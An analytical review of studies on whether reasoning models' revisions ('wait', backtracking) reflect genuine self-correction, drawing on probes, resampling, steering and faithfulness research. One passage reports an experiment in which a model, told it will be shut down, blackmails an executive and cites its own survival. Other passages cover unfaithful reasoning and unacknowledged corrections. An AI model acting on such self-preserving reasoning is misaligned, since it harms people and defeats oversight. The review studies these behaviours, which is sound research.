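In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for revisions anywhere in a trace. They trained small models with reinforcement learning on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles around a crowded grid to let one car out, and collected more than a million traces along the way. GPT-4o marked a shift wherever a trace contained both an explicit cue, such as "wait", and a real change, such as rejecting an earlier idea or switching methods.

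The judge found shifts in 6.31% of the traces. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced about 70% of all the traces. Its answers were right 2.57% of the time when the trace contained a shift, compared with 16.44% when it didn't. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are "symptoms of unstable inference behavior" and not a mechanism for self-correction.

Most of that difference comes from mixing the three tasks. About 83% of the small model's shifted traces came from Rush Hour, and the model solved almost none of those puzzles with or without a shift. In mathematics, 14.4% of shifted traces ended in the right answer, compared with 32.7% of the others. That gap of 18.35 points shrank to 8.3 when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem. In the crosswords, shifted traces were right more often (20.1% against 9.6%), but that advantage was not statistically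 clear among attempts at the same clue.

Their figures for DeepSeek-R1 are hard to use. In the main text, shifts occur in at most 0.25% of R1's traces on MATH-500, but in the tables and appendix the figure is about 5%. The 5% figure is probably right, because the tables also give counts, such as 188 shifts in 4,000 traces. A bigger problem is that R1's accuracy was between 53% and 56% for traces without a shift, whereas R1-0528 scored 98.4% on the same benchmark in tests by Kang and colleagues.

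A likely cause is the mathematics prompt, which sets a limit of 750 tokens. R1-0528 used about 4,400 tokens per MATH-500 problem when allowed more. Under a tight limit, a model that changes course may run out of tokens before it answers, so its shifted traces would do worse even if every shift was a good idea. The small models had the same limit on mathematics.

### How useful revision can go with wrong answers

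Even if space is unlimited and revision helps, revised traces could be less accurate than unrevised ones. Suppose a model writes 1,000 traces on easy problems and 1,000 on hard ones, and revises far more often on the hard ones. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Problems | Traces without revision | Traces with revision |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 810 of 900 right (90%) | 95 of 100 right (95%) |
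| Hard | 40 of 200 right (20%) | 240 of 800 right (30%) |
| All | 850 of 1,100 right (77%) | 335 of 900 right (37%) |

Revision raises accuracy by 5 points on the easy problems and by 10 on the hard ones. If the model never revised, it would get 900 easy and 200 hard traces right, or 55% of the total. With revision it gets 1,185 right, or 59%. In the bottom row, revised traces are right half as often as the others, mostly because the model revises more often on hard problems.

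Comparing attempts at a single problem removes this effect but leaves a similar one. Suppose a model tries one problem 100 times and makes a slip in 40 attempts. It revises 30 of those 40 and reaches the right answer in 15. Revision has raised the number of right answers from 60 to 75, but only 15 of the 30 revised attempts are right (50%), compared with 60 of the 70 unrevised ones (86%). The revised attempts do worse because they all contained a slip.

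The small model's remaining gap of 8.3 points in mathematics could arise in this way, or because revision does harm. Lower accuracy after revision is in one respect to be expected if the model is correcting itself, since a model that revises in response to errors will revise mostly in attempts that are going badly. Observed traces can't show which explanation is right, so testing them requires making a model revise, or stopping it from revising, and seeing what happens to the answer.

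### Provoking revision and preventing it

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro prompted models to revise their answers by running them again with an added instruction: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." For Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones. The gain was larger for answers the model had been less certain about. The last two columns of the table are calculated from counts like these.

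| Model | First pass | Second pass | Wrong answers put right | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

The smallest model corrected its wrong answers at the same rate as it changed right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy rose because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At those rates, a model that was right more than about half the time would become less accurate by revising. Qwen2.5-7B corrected its wrong answers twice as often as it changed right ones to wrong, while Llama became less accurate.

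The experiment shows that prompting models to reconsider can change many of their conclusions. It is weaker evidence that the models found their errors, because a second attempt can succeed without identifying what went wrong in the first. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tried three other wordings, but in each they told the model that its reasoning was or might be wrong. A neutral instruction to solve the problem again would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra attempt.

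By contrast, Kang and colleagues cut revision short by training a small model to detect answers in a Qwen3-8B trace and end the reasoning at the first one. Averaged over the five benchmarks, this saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the number of wrong answers rose by about a quarter. Both conditions used the same problems, so difficulty can't explain the drop. The drop may slightly overstate what late revision contributes, because the detector sometimes seems to have stopped the reasoning too soon. On AIME 2025, accuracy with early stopping was 65.0%, although 67.9% of Qwen3-8B's first answers had been right.

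### Early repairs and late clusters

The effect of revision may also depend on when it happens. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied 100 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for each of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The same model, with its reasoning mode off, labeled each line of a trace and scored how likely it was to be a backtrack, a line that retracts, rechecks or redoes something. They counted backtracks that began within 500 words of each other as one cluster.

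At a fairly strict threshold, between 77% and 80% of the correct traces for the 2024 problems contained at least one backtrack, as did more than 98% of the incorrect ones. These rates are far above the 6.31% that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found. The definitions differ, but Qwen3-8B's traces were also longer, averaging nearly 9,000 words per problem. Their finding that shifts are rare therefore seems to apply to small models writing short traces, not to reasoning models in general.

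Right and wrong traces differed more in where the backtracks fell. The first backtrack typically came after about 2,500 words in right traces and about 3,500 in wrong ones. Right traces averaged about 1.2 clusters of two or more backtracks, compared with 3.9 in wrong traces. In the last twentieth of a trace, about 1.7% of lines were backtracks when the answer was right and nearly 10% when it was wrong. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that an early, isolated repair is often compatible with success, whereas repeated late reversals suggest that the model has stopped making progress.

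Measuring position as a share of the whole trace adjusts for the greater length of wrong traces, but not for difficulty. These comparisons pool the thirty problems from each year, and the hardest problems supply most of the wrong traces. A late cluster may also be a result of failure rather than its cause. A model must keep trying until it finds a solution, so a trace that never reaches one will tend to end in the middle of a search. A person who couldn't solve a problem might also keep searching until the end, so late clusters don't show that a trace lacks a single point of view.

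### When the opening is wrong

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, tested how well Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's output, recover from a bad start. They cut each AIME trace just before the first "Alternatively", which they treated as the end of the first step, and made the model answer immediately. If this early answer was wrong, the final answer of the full trace was also much more likely to be wrong. For the distilled model, final accuracy after a wrong early answer was 40% lower on average, 43% lower on the hardest group of questions and 33% lower on the easiest.

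Grouping the questions by difficulty makes it less likely that difficulty explains the whole drop. But an early answer can be wrong even if the first step contained no mistake, because the step may have been unfinished when the model had to answer.

A second experiment avoided this problem. Liao and colleagues took the summary at the end of a correct solution and removed the sentences that stated the answer. They began a new trace with the rest, either unchanged or with the correct number changed by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. Then they added "Alternatively" and let the model continue.

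The distilled model reached the right answer 94.8% of the time with the correct opening and 28.5% of the time with the altered one. Qwen3-8B reached it 71.4% and 37.0% of the time, respectively. Changing a number in the opening therefore changed many final answers, which is the kind of dependence List and Pettit's account requires. But the altered opening contained a mistake, and the models usually failed to correct it.

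The 66-point drop in the distilled model's accuracy overstates the harm from an altered opening, because the correct opening used for comparison nearly reveals the answer. In tests by Kang and colleagues, where the models started without an opening, the distilled model solved about 44% of the AIME problems and Qwen3-8B about 76%. Compared with those scores, an altered opening seems to lower accuracy by about 15 points for the distilled model and about 40 for Qwen3-8B, though the two studies may not have used exactly the same questions.

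Liao and colleagues say that the ability of these models to correct themselves has been overestimated. Still, the models recovered from more than a quarter of the altered openings, and Qwen3-8B from more than a third. The drop was much smaller on the researchers' own benchmark of flawed first steps, where none of the eight models they tested lost more than 11.4%. How often a model recovers probably depends a good deal on how convincing the mistake is, and a worked solution with one wrong number is very convincing.

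### Checks that confirm the answer

A defender of the self-correction reading can argue that reflections contribute to the unity of the trace even if most of them leave the answer unchanged. On this view, a check that finds no fault still helps maintain consistency, as the routine checks of List and Pettit's committee do, because it would have exposed a conflict if there had been one.

This reply holds for real checks, but some reflections only look like checks. After reaching n = 18, a model could divide 18 by 2 and by 3 and confirm that it lies between 13 and 20, or it could write "Wait, let me double-check. Yes, n = 18." Both passages are confirmatory under Kang and colleagues' definition, but only the first could have exposed an error. Telling them apart requires looking at what happens when the answer is wrong.

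On MATH-500, R1-0528 and Qwen3-8B usually replaced their wrong first answers, so at least some of their checks were real. On the AIME problems, when their first answer was wrong, their final answer usually was too. They may have noticed nothing, or they may have noticed a problem and been unable to solve it. The net figures don't distinguish these cases. Rovane's account doesn't require success, so on that account the second case would count much less against the models.

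A consistency check can also work correctly and still confirm a wrong answer. If a model misread the range in the invented problem as 20 to 30, it would answer 24. It could then verify that 24 is even, divisible by 3 and within the range it had written down. Under an accuracy score, this is a failed check, although the model's working contains no contradiction.

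## Revision compared with the model's internal state

A model that writes "Wait, let me double-check. Yes, n = 18" may have doubted the 18, or it may have been as sure before the check as after it. Readers can't tell which from the text alone. Researchers can learn more by estimating the model's likely answer from its internal activity and comparing that estimate with the reasoning trace at the same point. They can also alter the activity or the trace and see whether the answer changes.

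### Reading the answer early

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares revision with internal state in DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mainly tests recall across 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

Boppana and colleagues mainly used probes, which are small classifiers that predict something about a model from its internal activity. In each forward pass, every layer produces a list of numbers for the current token. The researchers recorded these numbers throughout each trace and trained probes to predict the model's final choice, whether or not it was correct. They cut the training traces off at random points so that the probes would work partway through a trace. A probe gives each option a probability, and the researchers treat the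 highest one as the model's confidence.

A probe that used the activity at one token predicted R1's final choice on MMLU-Redux only 32% of the time, barely better than guessing. A probe that combined the activity at all the tokens so far was right 88% of the time. The same kind of probe scored 28% after training on random answers, which suggests that the successful probe relied on information in R1's activity rather than working out the answers independently. The likely answer can be read reliably from the sequence of forward passes but not from any single pass, which fits the idea that the sequence is the candidate for an agent.

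Forced answering is a simpler method. The experimenter cuts a trace off, adds text that ends the reasoning and opens the final answer, and records the probability the model gives to each option. The experimenter could cut the invented trace just after "n = 15" and add "The answer is". This shows what the model would answer at that point, whereas a probe may pick up information that the network contains but doesn't use. For comparison, Boppana and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and name the option it had settled on, if any.

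On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answering predicted the final choice well from the start of the reasoning, long before Gemini could identify it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance, and for R1 they improved at about the same rate. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative if the model is already confident but continues as though the question were open. In one example, R1 had to say what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in one option was over 90% from the first step and stayed the same while R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

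Much of the text in such traces contributes little to the answer. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and took the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens. On easy questions, R1's internal activity predicts its answer earlier than its words do. List and Pettit's account ties belief to prediction, so on that account the activity is better evidence of what R1 believes. But early confidence doesn't make a later check fake, since a person who is 90% sure of an answer can still sensibly go through the other options.

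### Revision and confidence

Boppana and colleagues also had Gemini mark every step (paragraph) in which a model corrected itself, questioned its earlier reasoning or had an insight that changed its direction. They then selected the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. On MMLU-Redux, these were 215 of R1's 522 traces and 124 of gpt-oss's 514. The table gives the number of marked steps per 1,000.

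| Passage | R1, confident throughout | R1, other traces | gpt-oss, confident throughout | gpt-oss, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions earlier reasoning | 15 | 33 | 43 | 68 |
| Has an insight | 4 | 9 | 2 | 12 |
| Corrects itself | 1 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| All three | 20 | 45 | 53 | 96 |

Revisions and insights together were about twice as common in the less confident traces. This is some evidence that they reflect doubt, because a stylistic habit of writing them at a steady rate would not produce this difference.

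This result doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that these passages occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. R1's overall rate was 38 per 1,000 steps, which implies that around 15% of its marked passages came from traces that were confident throughout. The other traces need not contain a large shift either, since they would include one that rose steadily from 85% confidence to 99%.

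Difficulty could also explain part of the gap. R1 is probably less confident on harder questions, and a model that had learned to write "wait" whenever a question looks hard would produce the same pattern even if its confidence had no effect on the wording. Comparing several traces for the same question would help separate the two explanations.

*Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar link in models fine-tuned on R1's output. In logic puzzles, sentences such as "Is that possible?" had a lower average probability per token than sentences that restated the puzzle. But this probability measures how predictable the wording is, so it is weak evidence of whether the model doubted its answer.

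Boppana and colleagues ran a closer test of whether revisions happen near changes of belief. They counted a shift whenever the probability of the probe's leading answer changed by 20% from one step to the next, and looked for revisions within ten steps. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was about twice as likely to question its reasoning after a shift as in stretches without one, so the internal change tended to come first. They found no such relation on GPQA-Diamond, and a revision did not make a later shift much more likely on either benchmark.

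The paper is inconsistent about gpt-oss. The main text says revisions come before shifts on both benchmarks. The appendix reports that on MMLU-Redux the model questioned its reasoning after 59% of shifts, compared with 35% of stretches without a shift, and that the trend was the opposite on GPQA-Diamond. The results also varied considerably with the size of the window or of the shift, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no simple pattern.

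A model's belief could change before or after it starts to revise, and either order would be compatible with self-correction. A person may notice a mistake and then mention it, or may discover it only by starting to check. If revisions and changes of belief were unrelated, that would count against self-correction, but looking for both within a fixed number of steps can't establish this, because a check may take one sentence or fifty steps.

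In one of R1's traces, the text and the probe's prediction did change together. The question was what Python 3 outputs for the line "print tuple[0]", given a five-item tuple starting with "abcd". Python 2 would print the first item, but Python 3 requires parentheses after "print", so the line causes an error. The probe at first predicted the option that fits Python 2, and its confidence in that option rose to 90% as R1 went through the choices. At step 38, R1 turned to Python 3 and noted the difference between the versions. The text and the probe's prediction then moved away from the earlier answer at around the same time.

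This is close to what we should expect to see inside a model committed to consistency. R1 had a confident answer and dropped it after writing down a consideration that counted against it. That consideration had been available since the first line of the question, so R1 had until then failed to connect it with its answer. But Boppana and colleagues chose this trace to illustrate genuine reasoning, and one selected example can't show how often revision works this way.

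### A model that changes its answer without words

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can revise an answer before it writes anything. The model runs the same four layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Its developers varied the number of repeats during training, so its final layers can turn the internal state after any repeat into a prediction. Cui and Ye could therefore read the model's current answer without a probe.

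The researchers gave the model 260 questions with four options each, in 25 different orders, and let it run for 30 repeats. They counted a switch when one option led for at least three repeats in a row, and a different option later did the same and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of instances. For example, when asked how biologists classify starfish, the model first favoured "fish" and then moved to "echinoderm".

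Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34% higher in instances where the model switched answers. They don't say whether this is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points, but their other figures suggest it is relative. The new answer was correct in 52% of switches, so a 34-point gap would mean the model was right only about 18% of the time when it didn't switch, which is worse than guessing. A relative gain would put that figure at about 39%.

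In 72% of switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25%. A third is a fairer baseline, since every abandoned answer in their table was one of the three wrong options, but 72% is still far above it. Huginn seems to begin with a superficial match and then often replace it with a better answer. It also took 54% more repeats to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were unrelated to the question.

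So a network can move from a wrong answer to a right one without having learned to write "wait". It is less clear whether this amounts to correcting an error. The early repeats may be unfinished processing, in which case the model never concluded "fish" and had nothing to reject. In Pettit's terms, Huginn may be becoming more rational without reasoning, since nothing indicates that it compares two answers and finds that they conflict.

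The result also applies only indirectly to R1. Huginn feeds the output of its repeated layers back into them, so it can rework its internal state many times before writing a token. R1 has no such loop, so it may need to write out long revisions that Huginn can make internally. R1's written revisions would then have a function, wherever their wording came from.

### Reasoning with the words banned

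If words like "wait" improve a model's reasoning, the model should do worse without them. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) set the probability of words including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but", "however", "check", "verify" and "again" to practically zero whenever a model chose its next token. The table shows the results for three models that Wang and colleagues class as trained by reinforcement learning.

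| Model | AIME 2024, normal → banned | AIME 2025, normal → banned | Change in length, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | −14% |

The ban had no clear effect on accuracy, although a small loss could have gone unnoticed. With five runs of 30 problems, a difference of two points is three answers out of 150. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking did somewhat worse on visual reasoning tests under the ban, and lost 7 points on the benchmark where its traces shrank the most.

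The models also kept checking their work. On one competition problem, Qwen3-32B normally went through essentially the same algebra five times, with remarks such as "let me check again". With the words banned, it still rejected a false root and tested its solution in both original equations. This agrees with Kou and colleagues' experiment, in which training removed "wait" from a model while its accuracy rose.

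Three smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason from a larger model's outputs, lost over 5 points on AIME 2024 and over 12 on AIME 2025 under the ban. Wang and colleagues conclude that such distilled models depend on the words in a way that models trained by reinforcement learning don't. But the distilled models had 4 to 14 billion parameters and the others were mostly larger, so size may explain the difference. The list of banned words also includes ordinary ones such as "now", "other" and "any", and banning them may hurt a small model's performance more.

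*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports a milder result for a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. Making "wait", "but" and similar words less likely reduced its accuracy only slightly on problems at five levels of difficulty, and shortened responses by about 1,000 tokens. Inserting a single "wait" made the word about a hundred times more likely over the next twenty positions. Some occurrences of "wait" may therefore result from an earlier "wait" and not from a problem in the reasoning.

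These experiments separate the marker from the revision. Without the marker, strong models reach about as many right answers and still make at least some of their checks. Testing whether the checks matter requires removing a sentence's meaning, not only its opening word.

### Which sentences change the answer

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this by resampling. They cut a trace just before a sentence S and had the model continue 100 times. They kept the continuations in which the next sentence, T, differed in meaning from S, and compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that included S. They define the importance of S as

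importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

Here A is the final answer when S stays in, A′ is the final answer when T replaces it, and ≉ means "is not similar to". D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions move apart. Suppose the model in the invented trace ends on 18 in 90% of continuations that include "Wait, 15 is odd" and on 15 in the other 10%. When other sentences replace it, the model ends on 18 in only 40% and on 15 in 60%. The importance of the sentence is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. If the model reached 18 equally often without the sentence, because it usually corrected the error later, the importance would be 0.

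Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one right and one wrong for each of ten hard mathematics problems. Sentences that made a plan and sentences that expressed doubt or backtracked had consistently more effect on the answer than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. Their category for doubt is broad and includes expressions of confusion as well as backtracking. Still, this is direct evidence that such sentences influence the answer and don't only accompany the reasoning that produces it.

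Forced answering had instead suggested that calculations matter most, because it gives the model no time to carry out what a plan or a doubt has started. This may also help explain why Boppana and colleagues found no stable timing. A doubt can change the direction of the reasoning long before it changes the answer the model would give if stopped.

One of the twenty traces contains a full self-correction. The model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit stands for four binary digits, so the model first answers 5 × 4 = 20. At sentence 12 it decides to recheck this, and at sentence 13 it starts converting the number to decimal. It gets 419,430, which has 19 binary digits, and notes that this disagrees with the earlier 20. After checking both steps of the conversion, it finds that it had wrongly counted a leading zero, since 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110.

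Resampling showed that the model's chance of a right answer had been falling since sentence 6 and rose sharply at sentence 13. Bogdan and colleagues then blocked later passes from using the stored results for particular sentences, and measured how much this changed the probabilities of later tokens. Blocking sentence 12, where the model decided to recheck 20, had one of its largest effects on the sentence that notes the disagreement, and also strongly affected the final explanation of why 20 was wrong.

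The intervention indicates that the passes that wrote the objection depended on the proposal they objected to, which the wording of a trace can't show. After checking its second answer, the model also went back to the conflict instead of just choosing one of the two numbers. Rovane would expect this from a single agent that finds a contradiction, and so would List and Pettit.

However, the evidence comes from one trace, and Bogdan and colleagues say they haven't formally examined error correction. Blocking attention also puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Across the 20 traces, the effects of blocking correlated only weakly with those of resampling (0.20 on average).

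*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, found that the effect of a replacement sentence depends on where it comes from. In the test, a model handling a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down, and could blackmail him over an affair. The researchers inserted sentences of doubt, hesitation or moral concern into traces that led to blackmail. Sentences that people had written, or that came from other traces, hardly changed how often the model went on to blackmail him. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced when resampled at that point had larger effects, and in some cases stopped the blackmail entirely.

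Macar and colleagues suggest that models tend to ignore or correct text that doesn't fit what came before. This is a reason to be cautious about experiments that plant errors or add "Wait" by hand. A model may revise a planted error partly because it seems out of place, and may respond less to an added "Wait" than to one it wrote itself.

They also tested reasons that the model gave for its actions, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing every statement with that meaning from a trace had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. A stated reason can therefore appear in a trace and have little effect on what follows, and the same could be true of a stated diagnosis. In the invented trace, the apparent self-criticism "I went up by 3 there instead of 6" might be essential to reaching 18, or the model might reach 18 just as often without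 it. Resampling could show which is true.

Unstated influences can affect revision too. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong option. The word "wait" appeared 30% less often when the hint was present. For 40 questions on which the hint worked, they took a trace that never mentioned the hint and moved increasingly long parts of it to a prompt without the hint. The model chose the professor's option more often as they moved more of the trace, and the increase was usually gradual.

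The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, including whether to reconsider. A model that rechecks less often when it leans towards a suggested answer isn't writing "wait" at fixed intervals, but it also isn't weighing the professor's opinion. Rovane's account would require it to do so if that opinion belongs to its point of view.

### Setting off backtracking from inside

Other researchers have triggered revision by changing the network's activity and leaving the text alone. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, worked with small models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. They collected traces on 500 tasks and had GPT-4o label the places where a model abandoned its approach for another. At a given layer, they averaged the activity at these places, including the token just before each one,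 and subtracted the average over all the traces:

u = (mean activity at backtracking) − (mean activity overall)

The result, u, is a steering vector, a direction in the space of the network's possible states. Adding it to the network's activity while the model writes moves that activity towards the state typical of backtracking, and subtracting it does the opposite. On 50 new tasks, adding the vector made the models backtrack more and subtracting it made them do so less.

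Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of this direction. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it. They ran both models on the same traces, all written by the reasoning model, and computed a vector from each model. The most effective vectors came from activity 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

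The base model's vector induced backtracking in the reasoning model about as well as the reasoning model's own vector did. The two vectors were also similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. But neither vector made the base model backtrack. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected a state the base model already had to a new behaviour. Ward and colleagues also found that the base model's vector doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but", so later layers must turn the state into a decision to backtrack.

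The direction doesn't explain backtracking by itself. It is active in much of the text, including places where the model doesn't backtrack, and Ward and colleagues also found backtracking where it was inactive. They suspect it is one of several signals that act together. Adding random noise to the model's activity also made it write "wait" more often, though their vector had a much larger effect. Their results concern a single reasoning model, and they measured the effect of steering by counting "wait" and "hmm".

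### Reflex or control mechanism

One could take these results as evidence that backtracking is a reflex. The experimenter adds the same list of numbers whatever the model is working on, and nothing in the list describes a mistake. If adding it is enough to make the model backtrack, backtracking doesn't require an underlying conflict.

Steering shows that backtracking has an internal trigger, but not what activates the trigger when nobody is steering. Similarly, if a clerk falsely told List and Pettit's committee that its record contained a contradiction, the members would reopen the record. This would show that they act on such reports, but not whether the clerk's reports are usually true.

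A trigger that works for any subject could even be an advantage. Models make mistakes in arithmetic, in logic and in reading the question, and it would be hard to learn a separate way of going back for each. If processes that detect different problems can activate the same direction, one mechanism can handle them all. This would also fit Rovane's demand for overall unity better than a collection of separate reflexes.

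The findings of Ward and colleagues are compatible with such a mechanism, since the direction appears before the backtracking and acts through later layers. But they don't establish what the direction represents, which could be uncertainty or only the end of a line of thought. A model that backtracked whenever a line of thought ended would be reproducing a pattern in its training texts. The effect of noise is also ambiguous. Noise may damage the reasoning and so give the model something to correct, or it may push the activity past a low threshold.

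The model's behavior after the trigger also matters. In the trace about binary digits, the model reconsidered both its results, kept 19 and dropped 20. If a steered model rechecked its steps, keeping a correct one and replacing an incorrect one, the content of the steps would determine the outcome even though steering had started the recheck. Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the text was backtracking, which doesn't distinguish useful rechecks from pointless ones.

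The planted errors that Kou and colleagues used could help settle the question. An experimenter could measure how active the direction is after an error and after the matching correct step, then subtract its vector. If the direction carries information about errors, subtracting it should reduce the model's sensitivity, d′. If it only sets how readily the model goes back, subtracting it should make "wait" rarer after both errors and correct steps, raising the criterion, c, but leaving d′ about the same.

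Steering could also test Rovane's point that an agent has to be as willing to give up a doubt as an answer. The experimenter would steer the model to doubt a correct step and see whether, after checking the step, the model withdraws the doubt or justifies it by changing the step.

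## Contradictions that no revision catches

Most of the experiments so far started from a revision, or from an error meant to provoke one. The answer to the third question, whether revision covers all the relevant attitudes, depends on the conflicts that remain after the model has finished. Some occur within one reasoning trace, and others occur between traces that the same model wrote for the same or closely related questions.

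A trace can contain two incompatible values without contradicting itself, as the invented trace does when it drops n = 15 for n = 18. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which sets out rules for marking faults in responses, counts a contradiction only if two claims can't both be true and the response presents both as valid, without withdrawing either. One form is an unretracted derivation that conflicts with the final answer. The invented trace would have had this fault if it had reached n = 15 and then answered 18 with no correction. Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *AbductionBench*, likewise score unresolved contradictions separately from backtracking.

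### Inside one trace

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) gives an example from DeepSeek-V3, R1's non-reasoning counterpart. In a school word problem, the difference between the prices of an orange and a pear equals the price of a banana. The orange and pear cost $120 together, and the pear costs $90. V3 subtracted the pear's price from the orange's and got −$60 for the banana. It wrote that a price can't be negative and that the problem presumably contained an error, then continued with $60.

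V3's final answer was right, but its working still prices the orange at 30, the pear at 90 and the banana at 60, while also setting the banana's price to the orange's minus the pear's, which is −60. V3 detected the conflict but changed only the number and left the equation that caused it. Rovane's word "overall" excludes this kind of piecemeal repair.

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for mistakes that a model later corrects without acknowledging them. In one response, GPT-4o wrote that a basket held y = 2 × y bananas, and two steps later used y = 2 × 70 = 140. They tested five models without reasoning traces on mathematics and physics questions, and found silent corrections in 0% to 2.14% of the correct responses. They report this as a negative result because the models had probably seen many of the questions in training and may have been working towards memorized answers. They didn't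 run this test on reasoning models.

Reasoning models can also make silent corrections, at least when an experimenter supplies the mistake. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models gave the right final answer after a reasoning trace that was wrong because researchers had deliberately corrupted it. To test whether the models were ignoring the trace and solving the problem again, the researchers either removed the question, leaving only the corrupted trace, or made the answer begin by referring back to the reasoning. The models, especially larger ones, still gave right answers. The test isn't conclusive, since a trace often restates its problem, but it suggests that the models can correct flawed reasoning without saying so.

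When a model corrects a value without saying so, the answer improves but the trace contains a contradiction. If List and Pettit's committee reversed its view of the candidate's teaching without recording the change, its later decisions might be coherent, but its minutes would contain both views. Whether the contradiction matters in a trace depends on which value the later passes use. If they use only the new one, the old one no longer affects the reasoning, and the contradiction remains only in the text. Rovane would still find no sign that the system treats the old value as its own mistake.

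The answer can also differ from the working and be worse. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports on 697 traces in which models miscounted a set of items. In 434 of them (62%), the answer couldn't be derived from the visible working. Some of these traces contradicted their answers, while others broke off, contained no counting, or confirmed a number that had appeared before the counting began. One model, given 37 items, answered 36 and claimed to have made multiple checks, but showed none of them. Because all 697 traces ended in a miscount, the 62% isn't a rate for traces in general. Most of the faults listed also involve missing support rather than contradiction.

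Arcuschin and colleagues checked correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, for clearly illogical steps that helped the model reach its answer and that it never acknowledged as faulty. After manual review, they found such steps in 2 of R1's 172 correct answers (1.2%), 5 of 114 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on (4.4%) and 13 of 69 with it off (18.8%). In one case, Claude needed to show that the determinant of a large matrix wasn't zero. It argued that the matrix wasn't zero and that a small part of it had a nonzero determinant, but neither fact shows that the full determinant is nonzero.

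These rates are lower bounds, but the models' assessments of their own steps are more informative. In a separate conversation, R1 classified all three of its confirmed bad steps as clearly illogical, and only 50 of its other 1,408 steps. The network could therefore recognise these faults, but the original traces contain no objection to them. Claude recognised 6 of its 10, though this is weaker evidence because the researchers had used the same model to find the candidates for review.

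Lack of time is a less convincing explanation for missed faults when so much of the trace goes to rechecking. Marjanović and colleagues found that after R1 breaks a problem down, it keeps returning to formulations it has already considered, which gets in the way of exploring new ones. They call this rumination. R1's repeated checks can also lack variety. A model that keeps rechecking the same steps may never reach a fault elsewhere.

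### Between traces

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for contradictions between traces by asking models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". They chose the pairs so that answering yes to both or no to both would be a contradiction. The 4,834 pairs covered facts such as where places are and when films were released, and each model answered every question ten times.

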